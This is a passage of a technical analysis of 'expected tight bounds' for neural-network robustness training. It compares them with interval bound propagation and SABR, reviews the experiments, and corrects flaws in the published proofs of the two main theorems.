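
ETB in effect replaces the ReLU network with a linear one and computes that network's exact interval. Input $j$ contributes $\varepsilon\,|\sum_i a_{2,i}M_{ii}A_{1,ij}|$ to the half-width, so paths with opposite signs cancel. They also cancel in the exact intervals that Mao and colleagues compare with IBP's.

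Random weights show how much this matters. Take a box centred on the origin, a block without biases, and independent zero-mean Gaussian weights. Every upper bound is then positive, so the mask keeps all $k$ hidden units. The average ETB width grows like $\sqrt k$ and the average IBP width like $k$, and for large $k$ their ratio is

$$\frac{\text{average IBP width}}{\text{average ETB width}}\approx\sqrt{\frac{k}{2\pi}} ,$$

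or about 9 at $k=500$. On a very small box around a typical input, hardly any units are unstable, so ETB almost equals the exact range. The ratio is then about 12.6, the inverse of the tightness of 0.08 given earlier for IBP.

In the same calculation for a box at the origin, ETB bounds are wider than IBP bounds on average when the block has five or fewer hidden units, because so few units leave little to cancel. The mask gives an unstable neuron its whole range from $l$ to $u$, whereas IBP gives it only the part from 0 to $u$. Alsubaihi and colleagues also construct an example in which ETB bounds are far wider than IBP bounds, using units that are off on nearly all of the box.

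### Networks A and B

On the example square the upper bounds of A's hidden units are 2, 2 and 1, so the mask keeps all three. The affine function is

$$(x_1+x_2)+(x_1-x_2)-x_1=x_1 ,$$

and the ETB interval is [−1, 1]. It contains the exact range [0, 1] and has a tightness of 0.5. The best single-neuron relaxation gives [−0.5, 2], with a tightness of 0.4. ETB has the better upper end and the worse lower end.

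In B, both upper bounds are 2 and the mask keeps both units. Their slopes cancel, because $(x_1+x_2)+(-x_1-x_2)=0$, so the ETB interval is [0, 0], although the network outputs 2 at the corner (1, 1). The same cancellation let the linear relaxation find the exact range of B, because its two upper lines also have constant terms, which add up to 2, while the mask has none.

Moving the box shows that the good result for A is partly due to a lucky choice of position. The table uses $\varepsilon=1$ throughout. Coverage, written Γ, is the fraction of the exact range's length that lies inside the computed interval.

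| Network | Box centre | Exact range | ETB | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0, 0) | [0, 1] | [−1, 1] | 1 |
| A | (0, 1) | [0, 2] | [−1, 1] | 0.5 |
| B | (0, 0) | [0, 2] | [0, 0] | 0 |
| B | (0.5, 0) | [0, 2.5] | [0, 0] | 0 |
| B | (2, 1) | [1, 5] | [1, 5] | 1 |

In the fourth row, B outputs 0.5 at the centre of the box, so the ETB interval does not contain even the output for the undisturbed input. In the last row, one unit is always on and the other always off, so ETB is exact.

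A useful test of the bounds needs to measure both coverage and width, because any interval that is wide enough has a coverage of 1.

### Deeper networks

For a network without biases, with weight matrices $A_1,\dots,A_L$, Alsubaihi and colleagues repeat the replacement layer by layer. They start from $G_0=A_1$ and compute

$$M_i=\mathrm{diag}\big(\mathbb 1\{G_{i-1}x+\varepsilon|G_{i-1}|\mathbf 1\ge0\}\big),\qquad G_i=A_{i+1}M_iG_{i-1},$$

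where the indicator $\mathbb 1$ is 1 for each entry that satisfies the condition and 0 otherwise. The output interval is $G_{L-1}x\mp\varepsilon|G_{L-1}|\mathbf 1$. Biases only add a constant to each affine map. The papers call this blockwise propagation, but no interval passes from one block to the next. Each step extends a single linear map from the network's inputs, so cancellation can take place across all the layers.

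Depth adds a new source of error. In the first hidden layer the upper bounds are sound, so the mask never removes a unit that can be on. In later hidden layers the upper bounds come from the masked network and can be too low, so the mask may remove such a unit. Suppose a further hidden unit receives B's output minus 1. On the example square its input reaches 1, but ETB calculates the input as exactly −1 and switches the unit off. The final interval is [0, 0], while the true outputs run from 0 to 1.

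The recursion also takes a lot of computation for convolutional networks, because $G_i$ needs one column for every network input, or 3,072 coefficients per neuron for a small colour photograph. Alsubaihi and colleagues therefore take the masks for convolutional networks from IBP's upper bounds, which doesn't change the result for a single block. With every mask known in advance, a program can compute the final matrix backwards from the outputs, using one backward pass per output. IBP's bounds are sound, so these masks never remove an active unit, but they keep many units that are always off.

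### Tests on random networks

The first experiment checks whether ETB contains the network's outputs. Alsubaihi and colleagues drew Gaussian weights and a Gaussian input $x$, used PyTorch's default biases, and set $\varepsilon=0.1$. They estimated the exact range from the smallest and largest outputs on $10^6$ random points in the box plus all $2^n$ corners. They repeated this 1,000 times for each combination of $n$ inputs and $k$ hidden units and reported the average coverage.

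Coverage rose with the number of inputs, whatever the number of hidden units. Even with 1,000 hidden units, 15 inputs were enough for average coverage to reach 100%. In deeper networks with as many neurons per layer as inputs, coverage was higher with 20 inputs than with 10. In the paper's plots of five-layer networks with 100 neurons per hidden layer, the ETB intervals fell far short of enclosing the outputs when there were two inputs, as in A and B, but nearly always enclosed them when there were 20. IBP's intervals for the 20-input networks were about 370 to 570 wide at $\varepsilon=0.25$, too wide to draw on the same plots.

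Sampling tends to overestimate the coverage, because ETB can contain every sampled output and still miss the network's extremes. Adding the corners to the sample helps, because a function that is nearly linear on the box has its extremes at or near them, but a ReLU block can have an extreme elsewhere. On the box centred on (0.5, 0), B's outputs at the corners lie between 0.5 and 2.5, although its exact range starts at 0. A million random points are easily enough to reveal the missing outputs in two dimensions, but they cover a twenty-dimensional box only sparsely.

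The setting is also fairly mild because, with 15 inputs and $\varepsilon=0.1$, only about a quarter of the hidden units are unstable, and the mask treats the rest correctly. An average over 1,000 networks can also look excellent even if a minority of them have poor coverage.

A second experiment compares the widths of the ETB and IBP bounds. For single blocks, ETB became narrower relative to IBP as the number of inputs or hidden units increased, which fits the cancellation argument. For fully connected networks with 500 inputs and 500 neurons per layer, the ratio of IBP width to ETB width grew with depth and exceeded $10^6$ at ten layers.

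That factor mostly measures how loose IBP is. The depth result of Mao and colleagues implies that, in a random linear network of this size, IBP's average interval is at least 1.8 million times wider than the average exact interval. Any method that lets terms cancel across layers would therefore look far tighter than IBP, whether or not its interval was in the right place. Alsubaihi and colleagues compared widths only with IBP, although they cite CROWN and Fast-Lin, which are sound and also allow this cancellation.

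### A trained network checked exactly

The strongest test of coverage uses a three-layer network that classifies MNIST digits with about 99% accuracy. Its 784 inputs make it infeasible to check every corner, so Alsubaihi and colleagues used mixed-integer programming to compute the exact ranges for 100 randomly chosen images.

| $\varepsilon$ | Average coverage | Lowest coverage | IBP width divided by ETB width |
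|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 17.4 |
| 0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 15.3 |
| 0.03 | 0.97 | 0.635 | 14.6 |

This is evidence that ETB can work on a trained network, whose weights are no longer independent Gaussian draws. At the two smaller radii, it enclosed the exact range every time. At 0.03, it failed on some images, and in the worst case it missed more than a third of the range. A user with only the ETB interval could not tell on which images it had failed.

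The table shows less about tightness, because the papers do not report the widths of the exact ranges. They do report that the IBP intervals were wider than the ETB intervals by an average of 644, 1,382 and 2,255 at the three radii. If the ratio of IBP to ETB width was similar across images, the ETB intervals were roughly 39, 97 and 166 wide. These may have been much wider than necessary, which would make their full coverage less impressive.

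The radii are small too. Alsubaihi and colleagues then trained MNIST networks with $\varepsilon$ from 0.1 to 0.4, at least three times the radius at which coverage had already started to fail.

### Training with the narrow interval

The purpose of ETB is to make robust training easier. The training loss is

$$\ell(f(x),y)+\kappa\,\ell(z,y),$$

where $\ell$ is the usual classification loss, $f(x)$ contains the network's scores and $y$ is the correct label. The vector $z$ combines the lower end of the interval for the correct label's score with the upper ends for all the other labels. With sound intervals, $z$ is a pessimistic set of scores, and the second term bounds the worst loss on the box from above. With ETB it can be too optimistic. For a network like B the interval has zero width, so the second term would add no penalty for sensitivity to the input.

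IBP training usually needs a schedule that changes $\kappa$ or $\varepsilon$ gradually, because the intervals are wide at first. Alsubaihi and colleagues kept both constant for ETB. They trained small, medium and large convolutional networks on MNIST, and on CIFAR-10 with radii from 2/255 to 0.1. For both methods they searched over three learning rates and two scalings of the scores. They measured robustness as the share of test images that survive projected gradient descent (PGD), averaged over four test radii. PGD is an attack that starts at a point in the box, repeatedly steps in a direction that raises the loss, and moves back into the box whenever it leaves.

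ETB training worked for every architecture and radius, but IBP training worked on the large MNIST network only at $\varepsilon=0.1$. The ETB networks always resisted the attack better than ordinarily trained ones, and their accuracy was similar, or sometimes higher on the large models. IBP networks were highly robust but lost much more accuracy.

These results don't certify that any image is robust. If PGD finds no adversarial input for an image, a stronger attack may still find one. The paper doesn't report how many images a sound verifier could certify for either the ETB or the IBP networks, although certification is the main reason to accept IBP's loss of accuracy. The comparison also includes only ordinary and IBP training. It omits adversarial training, which is the natural baseline for robustness to PGD because it optimises against PGD directly.

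The accuracy cut-off also affects the 2019 comparison. Alsubaihi and colleagues dropped every MNIST model below 97.5% and every CIFAR-10 model below 40%, treating these as failed runs. Mao and colleagues later trained a seven-layer MNIST network with IBP at $\varepsilon=0.3$. It reached 97.44% accuracy, just under the cut-off, and a verifier certified it on 93.26% of the test images. Much of the difference from the 2019 results comes from better techniques, such as the initialisation and batch normalisation of Shi and colleagues. According to *CTBENCH* (2024), a benchmark for certified training, every later IBP-based method has adopted such techniques. The 2019 comparison therefore used a much weaker form of IBP than today's.

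### Tighter bounds can train worse networks

The case for ETB assumes that narrower intervals make better training objectives. For sound bounds, experiments have repeatedly shown the opposite, a result known as the paradox of certified training. In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) trained the same MNIST network with several relaxations and certified each resulting network with the relaxation used to train it. They scored each relaxation's tightness by plotting the share of images it certified at each radius on an ordinarily trained network and taking the area under the curve. This score differs from the width ratio used above, and a higher score means a tighter relaxation.

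| Relaxation used in training | Tightness score | Images certified at $\varepsilon=0.3$ |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | 86.8% |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7% |
| CROWN, with IBP for the hidden ranges | 2.15 | 75.4% |
| Fast-Lin | 3.00 | 69.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% |

hBox uses linear formulas for stable neurons and plain intervals for unstable ones, so it is never looser than IBP. With perfect optimisation it could not do worse, because its best network would certify at least as many images as IBP's best network. Its lower score must therefore come from the search for good weights.

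Jovanović and colleagues point to two properties that make the search hard, discontinuity and sensitivity. To see the discontinuity, suppose $x$ lies between −1 and 1 and a network outputs $\mathrm{ReLU}(x+w)+1$. When the weight $w$ is just below zero, CROWN uses lower slope 0 and the lower bound is 1. When $w$ is just above zero, it uses slope 1 and the lower bound drops to about 0. The gradient on either side does not reflect this jump, so gradient descent cannot anticipate it. Sensitivity means how complicated the bound is as a function of the weights. If the first-layer weights move along a line, IBP's bounds change piecewise linearly. For a block with $k$ hidden units, the bounds from CROWN and Fast-Lin are ratios of polynomials whose degree can reach $2k$, and the possible degree rises steeply with depth.

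To test the first explanation, they deliberately loosened IBP's bounds in several ways. One version widened every interval before a ReLU by a fixed amount at each end. The others widened it by a smaller, varying amount that jumped as the weights changed, which made them strictly tighter but discontinuous. At one setting, the continuous version certified 80.0% of the images, the version with few jumps 81.8% and the version with the most jumps 57.0%. At a slightly larger setting, the last figure fell to 11.3%, about the score of a network that always gives the same answer. The benefit of tighter bounds therefore outweighed the harm from a few jumps, but many jumps ruined the training.

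This is strong evidence that continuity matters, though it doesn't show how much each property contributes to the results in the table. No tighter relaxation consistently beat IBP across four image datasets and several networks, although one beat it by 41.1% to 40.4% on a fully connected network for clothing images.

Jovanović and colleagues did not test ETB, but the same analysis applies to it. For a single unit $\mathrm{ReLU}(x+w)$ with $x$ between −1 and 1, ETB gives [0, 0] while $w$ is below −1. At $w=-1$ the mask switches on and the interval jumps to [−2, 0], so ETB is discontinuous. As long as the mask doesn't change, the ends of the interval are piecewise linear in the first-layer weights, so ETB's sensitivity is as low as IBP's. hBox, which came closest to IBP in the table, shares both properties. This might explain why ETB training ran smoothly, but the attack results alone are not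 enough to confirm it.

*Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (2024) attributes the paradox to rough loss surfaces and smooths the loss so that training can use tight relaxations. It also remarks that the leading methods add "artificial unsoundness" to IBP's bounds, which makes them related to ETB.

### Small boxes and mixed losses

SABR (Müller, Eckert and colleagues, 2022, *Certified Training*) is the best-known of these unsound methods. It first runs a PGD attack to find a bad input in the box. It then places a smaller box of radius $\lambda\varepsilon$ around that input, shifting it if necessary to stay inside the original, and applies IBP only to the smaller box. At $\lambda=1$ this is ordinary IBP training, and as $\lambda$ approaches 0 it becomes adversarial training.

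The example networks show how this differs from ETB. Let $\lambda=0.1$ and suppose the attack on B finds the corner (1, 1). The small box then covers 0.8 to 1 in each coordinate, and IBP gives an upper end of 2, which is exact. For A, if the attack finds (1, 0), the upper end is 1.4.

| Upper end on the example square | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 1 | 2 |
| IBP on the whole box | 4 | 4 |
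| IBP on the small box | 1.4 | 2 |
| ETB | 1 | 0 |

The small box always contains the input that the attack found, and IBP is sound on that box. The estimate therefore never falls below the worst output already found, a guarantee that ETB lacks. The estimate can still fall below the true worst case if the attack misses it.

Halving the box also shrinks the resulting interval by more than half. Müller and colleagues find that a typical linear or convolutional layer multiplies an interval's radius by 10 to 100. They also prove that, when the interval centres lean negative, the average radius after a ReLU grows faster than the radius before it. In trained networks, more ReLUs are off than on.

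SABR's unsoundness is harmless to the final guarantee, because it affects only the training. Afterwards, a sound branch-and-bound verifier checks the finished network on the full box. Mao and colleagues give results for a seven-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10:

| Training | $\varepsilon$ | Accuracy | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 2/255 | 67.9% | 55.9% |
| SABR | 2/255 | 79.2% | 62.8% |
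| IBP | 8/255 | 47.4% | 34.2% |
| SABR | 8/255 | 50.8% | 34.1% |

At the small radius, SABR is much better on both measures. At the large radius, it gains accuracy but certifies no more images. Experiments on a smaller network show the same dependence on the radius. COLT, which uses no IBP bounds, had a tightness of 0.009 at 2/255, yet a verifier certified 60.7% of the images, more than for IBP. At 8/255, the verifier certified 26.7% for COLT and 31.0% for IBP. How tight the finished network's bounds need to be therefore seems to depend on the size of the box.

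Small boxes have since been used beyond classifiers. *Support is All You Need for Certified VAE Training* (2025) studies variational autoencoders, which learn to compress data and reconstruct it. In a preliminary test, small boxes improved both ordinary and certified performance, but ordinary performance improved more.

Other methods keep the full box and add an adversarial attack. TAPS splits the network in two and trains the first part with IBP and the second with adversarial training. STAPS does the same but on a small box. MTL-IBP takes a weighted average of the loss on an attacked input and the IBP loss. Researchers call a loss expressive if it can be adjusted between these two extremes. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) reports that expressive losses give better accuracy than pure IBP training and do well under branch and bound. *Improving Certified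 Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes SABR's approximation as unsound but effective.

These networks may be hard to certify even if they do well against attacks. *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (2024) tuned SABR, MTL-IBP and a related loss for resistance to attacks rather than certificates, and IBP could then certify almost none of the test images. The ETB networks might do better or worse, and finding out would require running a sound verifier on them, as Müller and colleagues did for SABR.

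## The assumptions behind expected tight bounds, and whether the proof holds

In tests, ETB usually enclosed the exact range but sometimes missed a large part of it. Alsubaihi and colleagues support ETB with two theorems, the first stating that it is true in expectation and the second that it is narrower than IBP on average. The first theorem is correct, but its published proof has a serious gap, and a shorter argument proves it under much weaker assumptions. The second is false as stated, although ETB is usually narrower in practice. Neither theorem guarantees anything about a single network.

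### From "overwhelming probability" to "in expectation"

Alsubaihi, Bibi and colleagues (2019) released the first version of the work in May 2019 under another title, *Probabilistically True and Tight Bounds for Robust Deep Neural Network Training*, and promised "true bounds with overwhelming probability". For a large enough number of inputs $n$, the interval was supposed to contain the exact range for nearly every random network. A user could have relied on that, at least for networks drawn from the stated distribution.

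The theorem in the same paper is weaker because it gives only inequalities between averages over the weights, and "overwhelming probability" applies only to an intermediate step. By December 2019, Alsubaihi and colleagues had changed the abstract to "true bounds in expectation", which matches the theorem, and the final version of June 2021 keeps that wording.

The final version makes four assumptions:

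- The input is uniform on the box.
- The entries of $A_1$ and $a_2$ are independent Gaussian draws with mean zero.
- The number of inputs $n$ is large.
- For some multiplier $m$, the interval from $m$ standard deviations below the mean output to $m$ above it encloses the averaged exact range.

Write $[L_M,U_M]$ for the ETB interval and $[L_{\text{true}},U_{\text{true}}]$ for the exact range. Theorem 1 then states that

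$$\mathbb E[L_M]\le\mathbb E[L_{\text{true}}]\qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb E[U_{\text{true}}]\le\mathbb E[U_M],$$

where the averages are over $A_1$ and $a_2$.

### The published proof

The proof compares the averaged exact range with the averaged ETB interval by using a third interval, the mean output plus or minus $m$ standard deviations. It assumes that this third interval encloses the averaged exact range. The rest of the proof is meant to show that the averaged ETB interval is wider than the third interval.

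The proof first uses the central limit theorem to approximate the inputs of the hidden units by Gaussians. This works well for the bulk of the distribution when there are many inputs. For Gaussian weights and $n$ inputs, the excess kurtosis, which measures how far the tails differ from Gaussian ones, is about $-3.6/n$, or −0.005 for 784 inputs. But the theorem being proved concerns the largest and smallest outputs, and a Gaussian variable has no largest or smallest value. The approximation therefore can't locate the ends of the exact range, so the proof needs a separate assumption about $m$.

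The next step concerns the covariance of the hidden units' inputs. With fixed weights it is

$$\frac{\varepsilon^2}{3}A_1A_1^\top ,$$

which is not diagonal unless the rows of $A_1$ are orthogonal. The final version uses a diagonal covariance, which is right only if one also averages over $A_1$. For a fixed network the difference can be large. The two units of network B have correlation −1, and treating them as uncorrelated would raise the standard deviation of its output under Gaussian inputs from 0.49 to 0.67.

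This turns out not to damage the theorem. The off-diagonal terms enter the variance multiplied by products $a_ia_j$ of two different output weights, and these products average to zero. The first version starts from the full covariance and loses the off-diagonal terms at exactly this point. (It also uses the zero-mean variance formula described earlier, even for boxes centred elsewhere.)

The serious problem is in the last step. Let $|S|$ be the number of hidden units that the mask keeps. In the first version, the average ETB interval is wide enough provided that

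$$\frac{\mathbb E\sqrt{|S|}}{\sqrt k}\ \ge\ m\sqrt{\frac{\pi-1}{12\,n}} .$$

The width of the ETB interval grows like $n$ and the standard deviation like $\sqrt n$, so for fixed $m$ the right side tends to zero and the inequality holds once $n$ is large enough. The final version also compares $O(n)$ with $O(\sqrt n)$.

However, $m$ cannot stay fixed. The exact range also grows like $n$ when $\varepsilon$ is fixed, as the earlier gap between worst-case and typical outputs suggests. A box centred on the origin and a block without biases show this directly. Let $c$ be the corner of the box where $a_2^\top A_1x'$ is largest. Since $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-z)=z$,

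$$g(c)-g(-c)=a_2^\top A_1c=\varepsilon\,\big|a_2^\top A_1\big|\,\mathbf 1 .$$

The right side is half the width of the ETB interval, so the exact range of every such network is at least half as wide as its ETB interval. When a network has many hidden units, the average upper end of the exact range is therefore at least $\sqrt{3n/\pi}$ standard deviations above the mean, where the standard deviation includes variation over both inputs and weights. With 784 inputs, $m$ must be at least 27.

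Once $m$ grows like $\sqrt n$, both sides of the comparison grow like $n$, and the outcome depends on constants that the proof does not address. In this example, the average upper end of ETB is $\sqrt{12n/\pi}$ standard deviations above the mean, or about 55 for 784 inputs. The assumed $m$ would have to be large enough to enclose the exact range but no larger than 55, and assuming that such an $m$ exists amounts to assuming the theorem.

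### A proof that works

A different argument avoids all of this by treating only the signs of the output weights as random. The box, the first layer, and the sizes of the output weights are fixed, and the first layer can have any weights. Each sign is positive or negative with probability ½, independently of the others. Independent zero-mean Gaussian output weights have signs of this kind.

Units that are off on the whole box contribute nothing to the network or to ETB, so they can be left out. Pick one of the remaining units, with input $z(x')$ and output weight of size $|a|$, and let $c(x')$ now stand for the rest of the output. Averaging the maximum output over the sign of this one unit gives

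$$\frac12\max_{x',\,x''}\Big[c(x')+c(x'')+|a|\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(z(x'))-\mathrm{ReLU}(z(x''))\big)\Big],$$

where $x'$ and $x''$ are any two points in the box. A ReLU never changes by more than its input does, so the difference of ReLUs is at most $|z(x')-z(x'')|$. Swapping $x'$ and $x''$ leaves the rest of the bracket unchanged, so the maximum is the same with $z(x')-z(x'')$ in place of its absolute value. But that is the average maximum for a network in which this unit has no ReLU at all.

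Removing the ReLU from one unit therefore never lowers the average maximum. Removing it from every unit turns the network into ETB's affine function, so $\mathbb E[U_{\text{true}}]\le\mathbb E[U_M]$. Flipping all the signs gives the inequality for the lower end. Learning theorists call the step of removing a ReLU the contraction principle and use it to bound how well a class of functions can fit random noise.

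Theorem 1 holds for any number of inputs and hidden units, any box and any first layer, provided the signs of the output weights are random, independent of one another and independent of the first layer. It doesn't require the central limit theorem, a multiplier $m$ or Gaussian weights. The proof covers a single block. It does not carry over directly to deeper networks, because ETB's later masks depend on random weights and can remove active units.

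### What truth in expectation allows

The sign argument also shows that the theorem only compares two average widths. Flipping the sign of every output weight turns the upper end of the exact range into the negative of the lower end (apart from $b_2$), and the same is true of ETB, so both averaged intervals are centred on $b_2$. The theorem does not establish whether the interval for a particular network is in the right place.

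The first layer of network B makes this concrete. Keep that layer and the example square, and give each of the two output weights the value 1 or −1 at random. With $s=x_1+x_2$, there are four equally likely networks:

| Output weights | Function | Exact range | ETB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 (network B) | $\lvert s\rvert$ | [0, 2] | [0, 0] |
| −1, −1 | $-\lvert s\rvert$ | [−2, 0] | [0, 0] |
| 1, −1 | $s$ | [−2, 2] | [−4, 4] |
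| −1, 1 | $-s$ | [−2, 2] | [−4, 4] |
| Average | | [−1.5, 1.5] | [−2, 2] |

ETB holds in expectation here, as the theorem requires. But it covers none of the exact range for half of the networks, and this is offset in the average only because it is twice as wide as necessary for the other half.

Intersecting the ETB interval with the IBP interval never widens it, but the result may no longer be true in expectation. Because IBP is sound, the intersection never removes an output that the network can produce. For the last two networks, IBP gives [−2, 2] and the intersection is exact, but the averaged interval shrinks to [−1, 1], which no longer encloses [−1.5, 1.5]. An interval can therefore be true in expectation partly because it includes values that the network cannot output.

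The stronger guarantee in the first version does hold in the limit where $n$ grows, $k$ and $\varepsilon$ stay fixed, and all the weights are drawn independently from Gaussians. The inputs of the hidden units form a vector with $k$ entries, and the box produces a region of such vectors. Relative to its size, this region approaches a ball around the origin, with a radius $R$ that grows like $n$. On a ball, the largest output is $b_2+R\|a_2^+\|_2$, reached by raising the units with positive output weights and leaving the others at zero. The upper end of ETB, $b_2+R\|a_2\|_2$, is at least as high, and its lower end is likewise at least as low as the smallest output.

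When $n$ is much larger than $k$, ETB therefore encloses the exact range of nearly every random block. If the output weights are split evenly between the two signs, the ETB interval is about $\sqrt2$ times as wide as the exact range. This result agrees with the rise in coverage that Alsubaihi and colleagues measured as they added inputs, but it does not explain their full coverage with 15 inputs and 1,000 hidden units, which is far from this limit.

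### Theorem 2 and its condition

Theorem 2 compares the widths of the ETB and IBP intervals. Here $A_1$ and $b_1$ are fixed and only $a_2$ is random, with independent zero-mean Gaussian entries. Write $A_{1,j}$ for column $j$ of $A_1$, which contains the weights from input $j$ to all the hidden units. The theorem states that the average ETB width is at most the average IBP width if every column satisfies

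$$\frac{x_j}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,\mathbf 1^\top A_{1,j}+\frac{1}{2n}\,\mathbf 1^\top b_1\ \ge\ \varepsilon\left(\|A_{1,j}\|_2-\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\|A_{1,j}\|_1\right).$$

The norms on the right side are the column's Euclidean length and the sum of its absolute values. When a column has many weights of similar size, the sum is large compared with the Euclidean length, which makes the right side negative and the condition easier to meet. This reflects the cancellation between hidden units that makes ETB narrow.

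Two steps in the proof are flawed. The proof separates the units that are always on from the unstable ones and needs an inequality for each group, but it uses the norms of the whole column for both, although each group contains only some of the column's entries. The appendix also proves the theorem under a stronger condition than the one in the main text, requiring the left side of the inequality to be at least zero and the right side to be at most zero.

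The stronger condition almost never holds for random weights. Without biases, the left side is equally likely to be positive or negative for each column whose input is not zero. With $n$ such inputs, the probability that all the columns satisfy the condition is $2^{-n}$.

The theorem fails even under the stronger condition. One counterexample is a block with one input between −1 and 1 and nine hidden units. One unit computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, seven compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(x-2)$, and the last has weight 0 and bias 14. The left side of the condition is 0, because the centre of the box is 0 and the biases add up to 0. The column contains eight ones and a zero, so the right side is $\sqrt8-8/\sqrt{2\pi}\approx-0.36$. The block therefore satisfies both versions of the condition.

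Only the first unit varies on this box, since seven units are always off and the last is constant. If the first unit's output weight is $a$, IBP gives an interval of width $|a|$ and ETB gives one of width $2|a|$. ETB's interval is twice as wide for every draw of $a_2$, so Theorem 2 is false.

A correct criterion is easy to obtain, because both averages over Gaussian output weights have exact formulas. With $l$ and $u$ for the bounds on the hidden units' inputs, ETB is at most as wide as IBP on average exactly when

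$$\sum_{i}\big[\mathrm{ReLU}(u_i)-\mathrm{ReLU}(l_i)\big]\ \ge\ 2\varepsilon\sum_j\sqrt{\sum_{i:\,u_i\ge0}A_{1,ij}^2}\,.$$

On the example square, the left side is 5 and the right side is 6.3 for A's first layer, and they are 4 and 5.7 for B's. ETB is therefore wider than IBP on average for both first layers. This fits the earlier calculation that ETB needs more than five random hidden units to have an advantage over IBP at the origin. With hundreds of hidden units, the criterion is usually easy to meet, so the measured advantage of ETB is real even though the theorem does not establish it.

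### How mild is the condition?

To argue that the condition of Theorem 2 is mild, Alsubaihi and colleagues calculate the average of the bracket on its right side for standard Gaussian weights. This is Proposition 3 in the final version. They give it as

$$\sqrt2\,\frac{\Gamma\!\left(\frac{k+1}2\right)}{\Gamma\!\left(\frac k2\right)}-k\sqrt{\frac2\pi}\ \approx\ \sqrt k\left(1-\sqrt{\frac2\pi}\,\sqrt k\right),$$

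where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function.

The second term of the printed formula is too large. The absolute values in a column add up to $k\sqrt{2/\pi}$ on average, and the condition multiplies this sum by $1/\sqrt{2\pi}$, which gives $k/\pi$. The corrected expression is about $\sqrt k-k/\pi$, which is negative from $k=10$ onwards rather than from $k=2$.

This slip alone matters little because most hidden layers have more than ten units. A bigger problem is that the proposition concerns an average, while the theorem needs the condition to hold for each column of one matrix. The left side also averages to zero, but it fluctuates in a given matrix. The sum of a column's weights has standard deviation $\sqrt k$, and when that sum is negative and the input is positive, the left side is negative.

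Take $\varepsilon=0.1$, an input of size 1 and no biases. If the column's sum is one standard deviation below its mean, the condition becomes

$$-\frac{\sqrt k}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\ \ge\ 0.1\left(\sqrt k-\frac k\pi\right),$$

which requires about 250 hidden units. One column in six has a sum at least that low. With 784 inputs of size 1, some column will be about three standard deviations below its mean, and an even chance that every column passes takes about 1,800 hidden units. Smaller values of $\varepsilon$ need still more. The condition is therefore mild only for very wide layers or large boxes.

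### Too wide, or in the wrong place

Alsubaihi and colleagues acknowledge that ETB can do badly when the weights don't follow their assumptions. In their example of an ETB interval far wider than IBP's, the hidden weights are 1000, the biases are −999 and the output weights are −10. With one hidden unit for each of $n$ inputs, all between −1 and 1, the network is

$$g(x)=-10\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathrm{ReLU}(1000\,x_i-999).$$

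Each unit is on only when its input exceeds 0.999. Over the box, its pre-activation ranges from −1999 to 1. Every upper bound is positive, so the mask keeps every unit. IBP gives $[-10n,\ 0]$, which is the exact range here because no two units share an input. ETB gives $[-10n,\ 19990n]$, which is 2,000 times as wide.

This failure is relatively harmless because the interval contains every output of the network, and a user who also computes the IBP interval can discard the excess. Network B's ETB interval is instead too narrow. It is [0, 0], although the output reaches 2. A user can't see this error from the ETB interval alone, and intersecting it with the IBP interval [0, 4] leaves it unchanged.

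B's weights are also much less extreme than 1000 and −999. B needs only two hidden units with opposite incoming weights and output weights of the same sign, which is a natural way for a network to measure the size of a quantity regardless of its sign.

### Are trained weights Gaussian?

Alsubaihi and colleagues concede that independent Gaussian weights are a strong assumption for trained networks, but they consider it reasonable. Networks often start from such weights, and training often includes an $\ell_2$ penalty on the weights, which they argue encourages a Gaussian distribution. They also present histograms of the weights of networks trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with and without the penalty.

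Other measurements give different shapes for the weight distribution. Fortuin, Ober and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian Neural Network Priors Revisited*, trained a fully connected network with 100 hidden units per layer on MNIST. Very large weights were more common than in a Gaussian, and the tails were closer to those of a Laplace distribution. In a 20-layer residual network for CIFAR-10, the early layers also had heavy tails, but the later ones were nearly Gaussian.

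*Extended critical regimes of deep neural networks* (2022) applied a standard test of normality to 699 weight matrices from 10 pretrained networks and rejected the Gaussian hypothesis for 99.57% of the matrices. With so many weights per matrix, such a test can reject the hypothesis over even a small departure from it, but the paper's fits also showed heavy tails. *Addressing caveats of neural persistence with deep graph persistence* (2023) found more mixed results, with truncated Pareto and truncated normal distributions fitting the sizes of trained weights best.

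Heavy-tailed weights undermine the published assumptions, but the conclusion of Theorem 1 still holds for output weights of any size, as long as their signs are random and independent. Heavy tails also have little effect on the central limit step. With Laplace weights, the excess kurtosis of a hidden unit's input is about $-7.2/n$, which is only −0.009 for 784 inputs.

*Wide neural networks with general weights* (Celli, 2026) proves a related result for random weights instead of random inputs. If the weights are drawn independently from the same distribution, with enough finite moments, the network's output approaches a Gaussian as the width grows, even when the weights are not Gaussian. At a single input, the error in this approximation shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the width.

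These limits can be poor guides to narrow networks. In *Gaussian Pre-Activations in Neural Networks*, Wolinski and Arbel (2022) examine the common assumption that the inputs to hidden units in an untrained network are Gaussian. They find it justified as the width tends to infinity, but challenge it at finite width with both theory and experiments. They then construct special pairs of activation functions and weight distributions that keep these inputs Gaussian even in narrow networks.

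Dependence between weights matters more than the shape of their distributions, and a histogram of individual weights doesn't show it. Suppose the first layer of B has output weights $(r,r)$, where $r$ is a single draw from a standard Gaussian. A histogram of either output weight over many such networks would be a bell curve. But the network computes $r|x_1+x_2|$, and ETB gives [0, 0] on the example square for every $r$. The exact range, averaged over $r$, runs from about −0.8 to 0.8, so ETB's bounds don't hold even in expectation.

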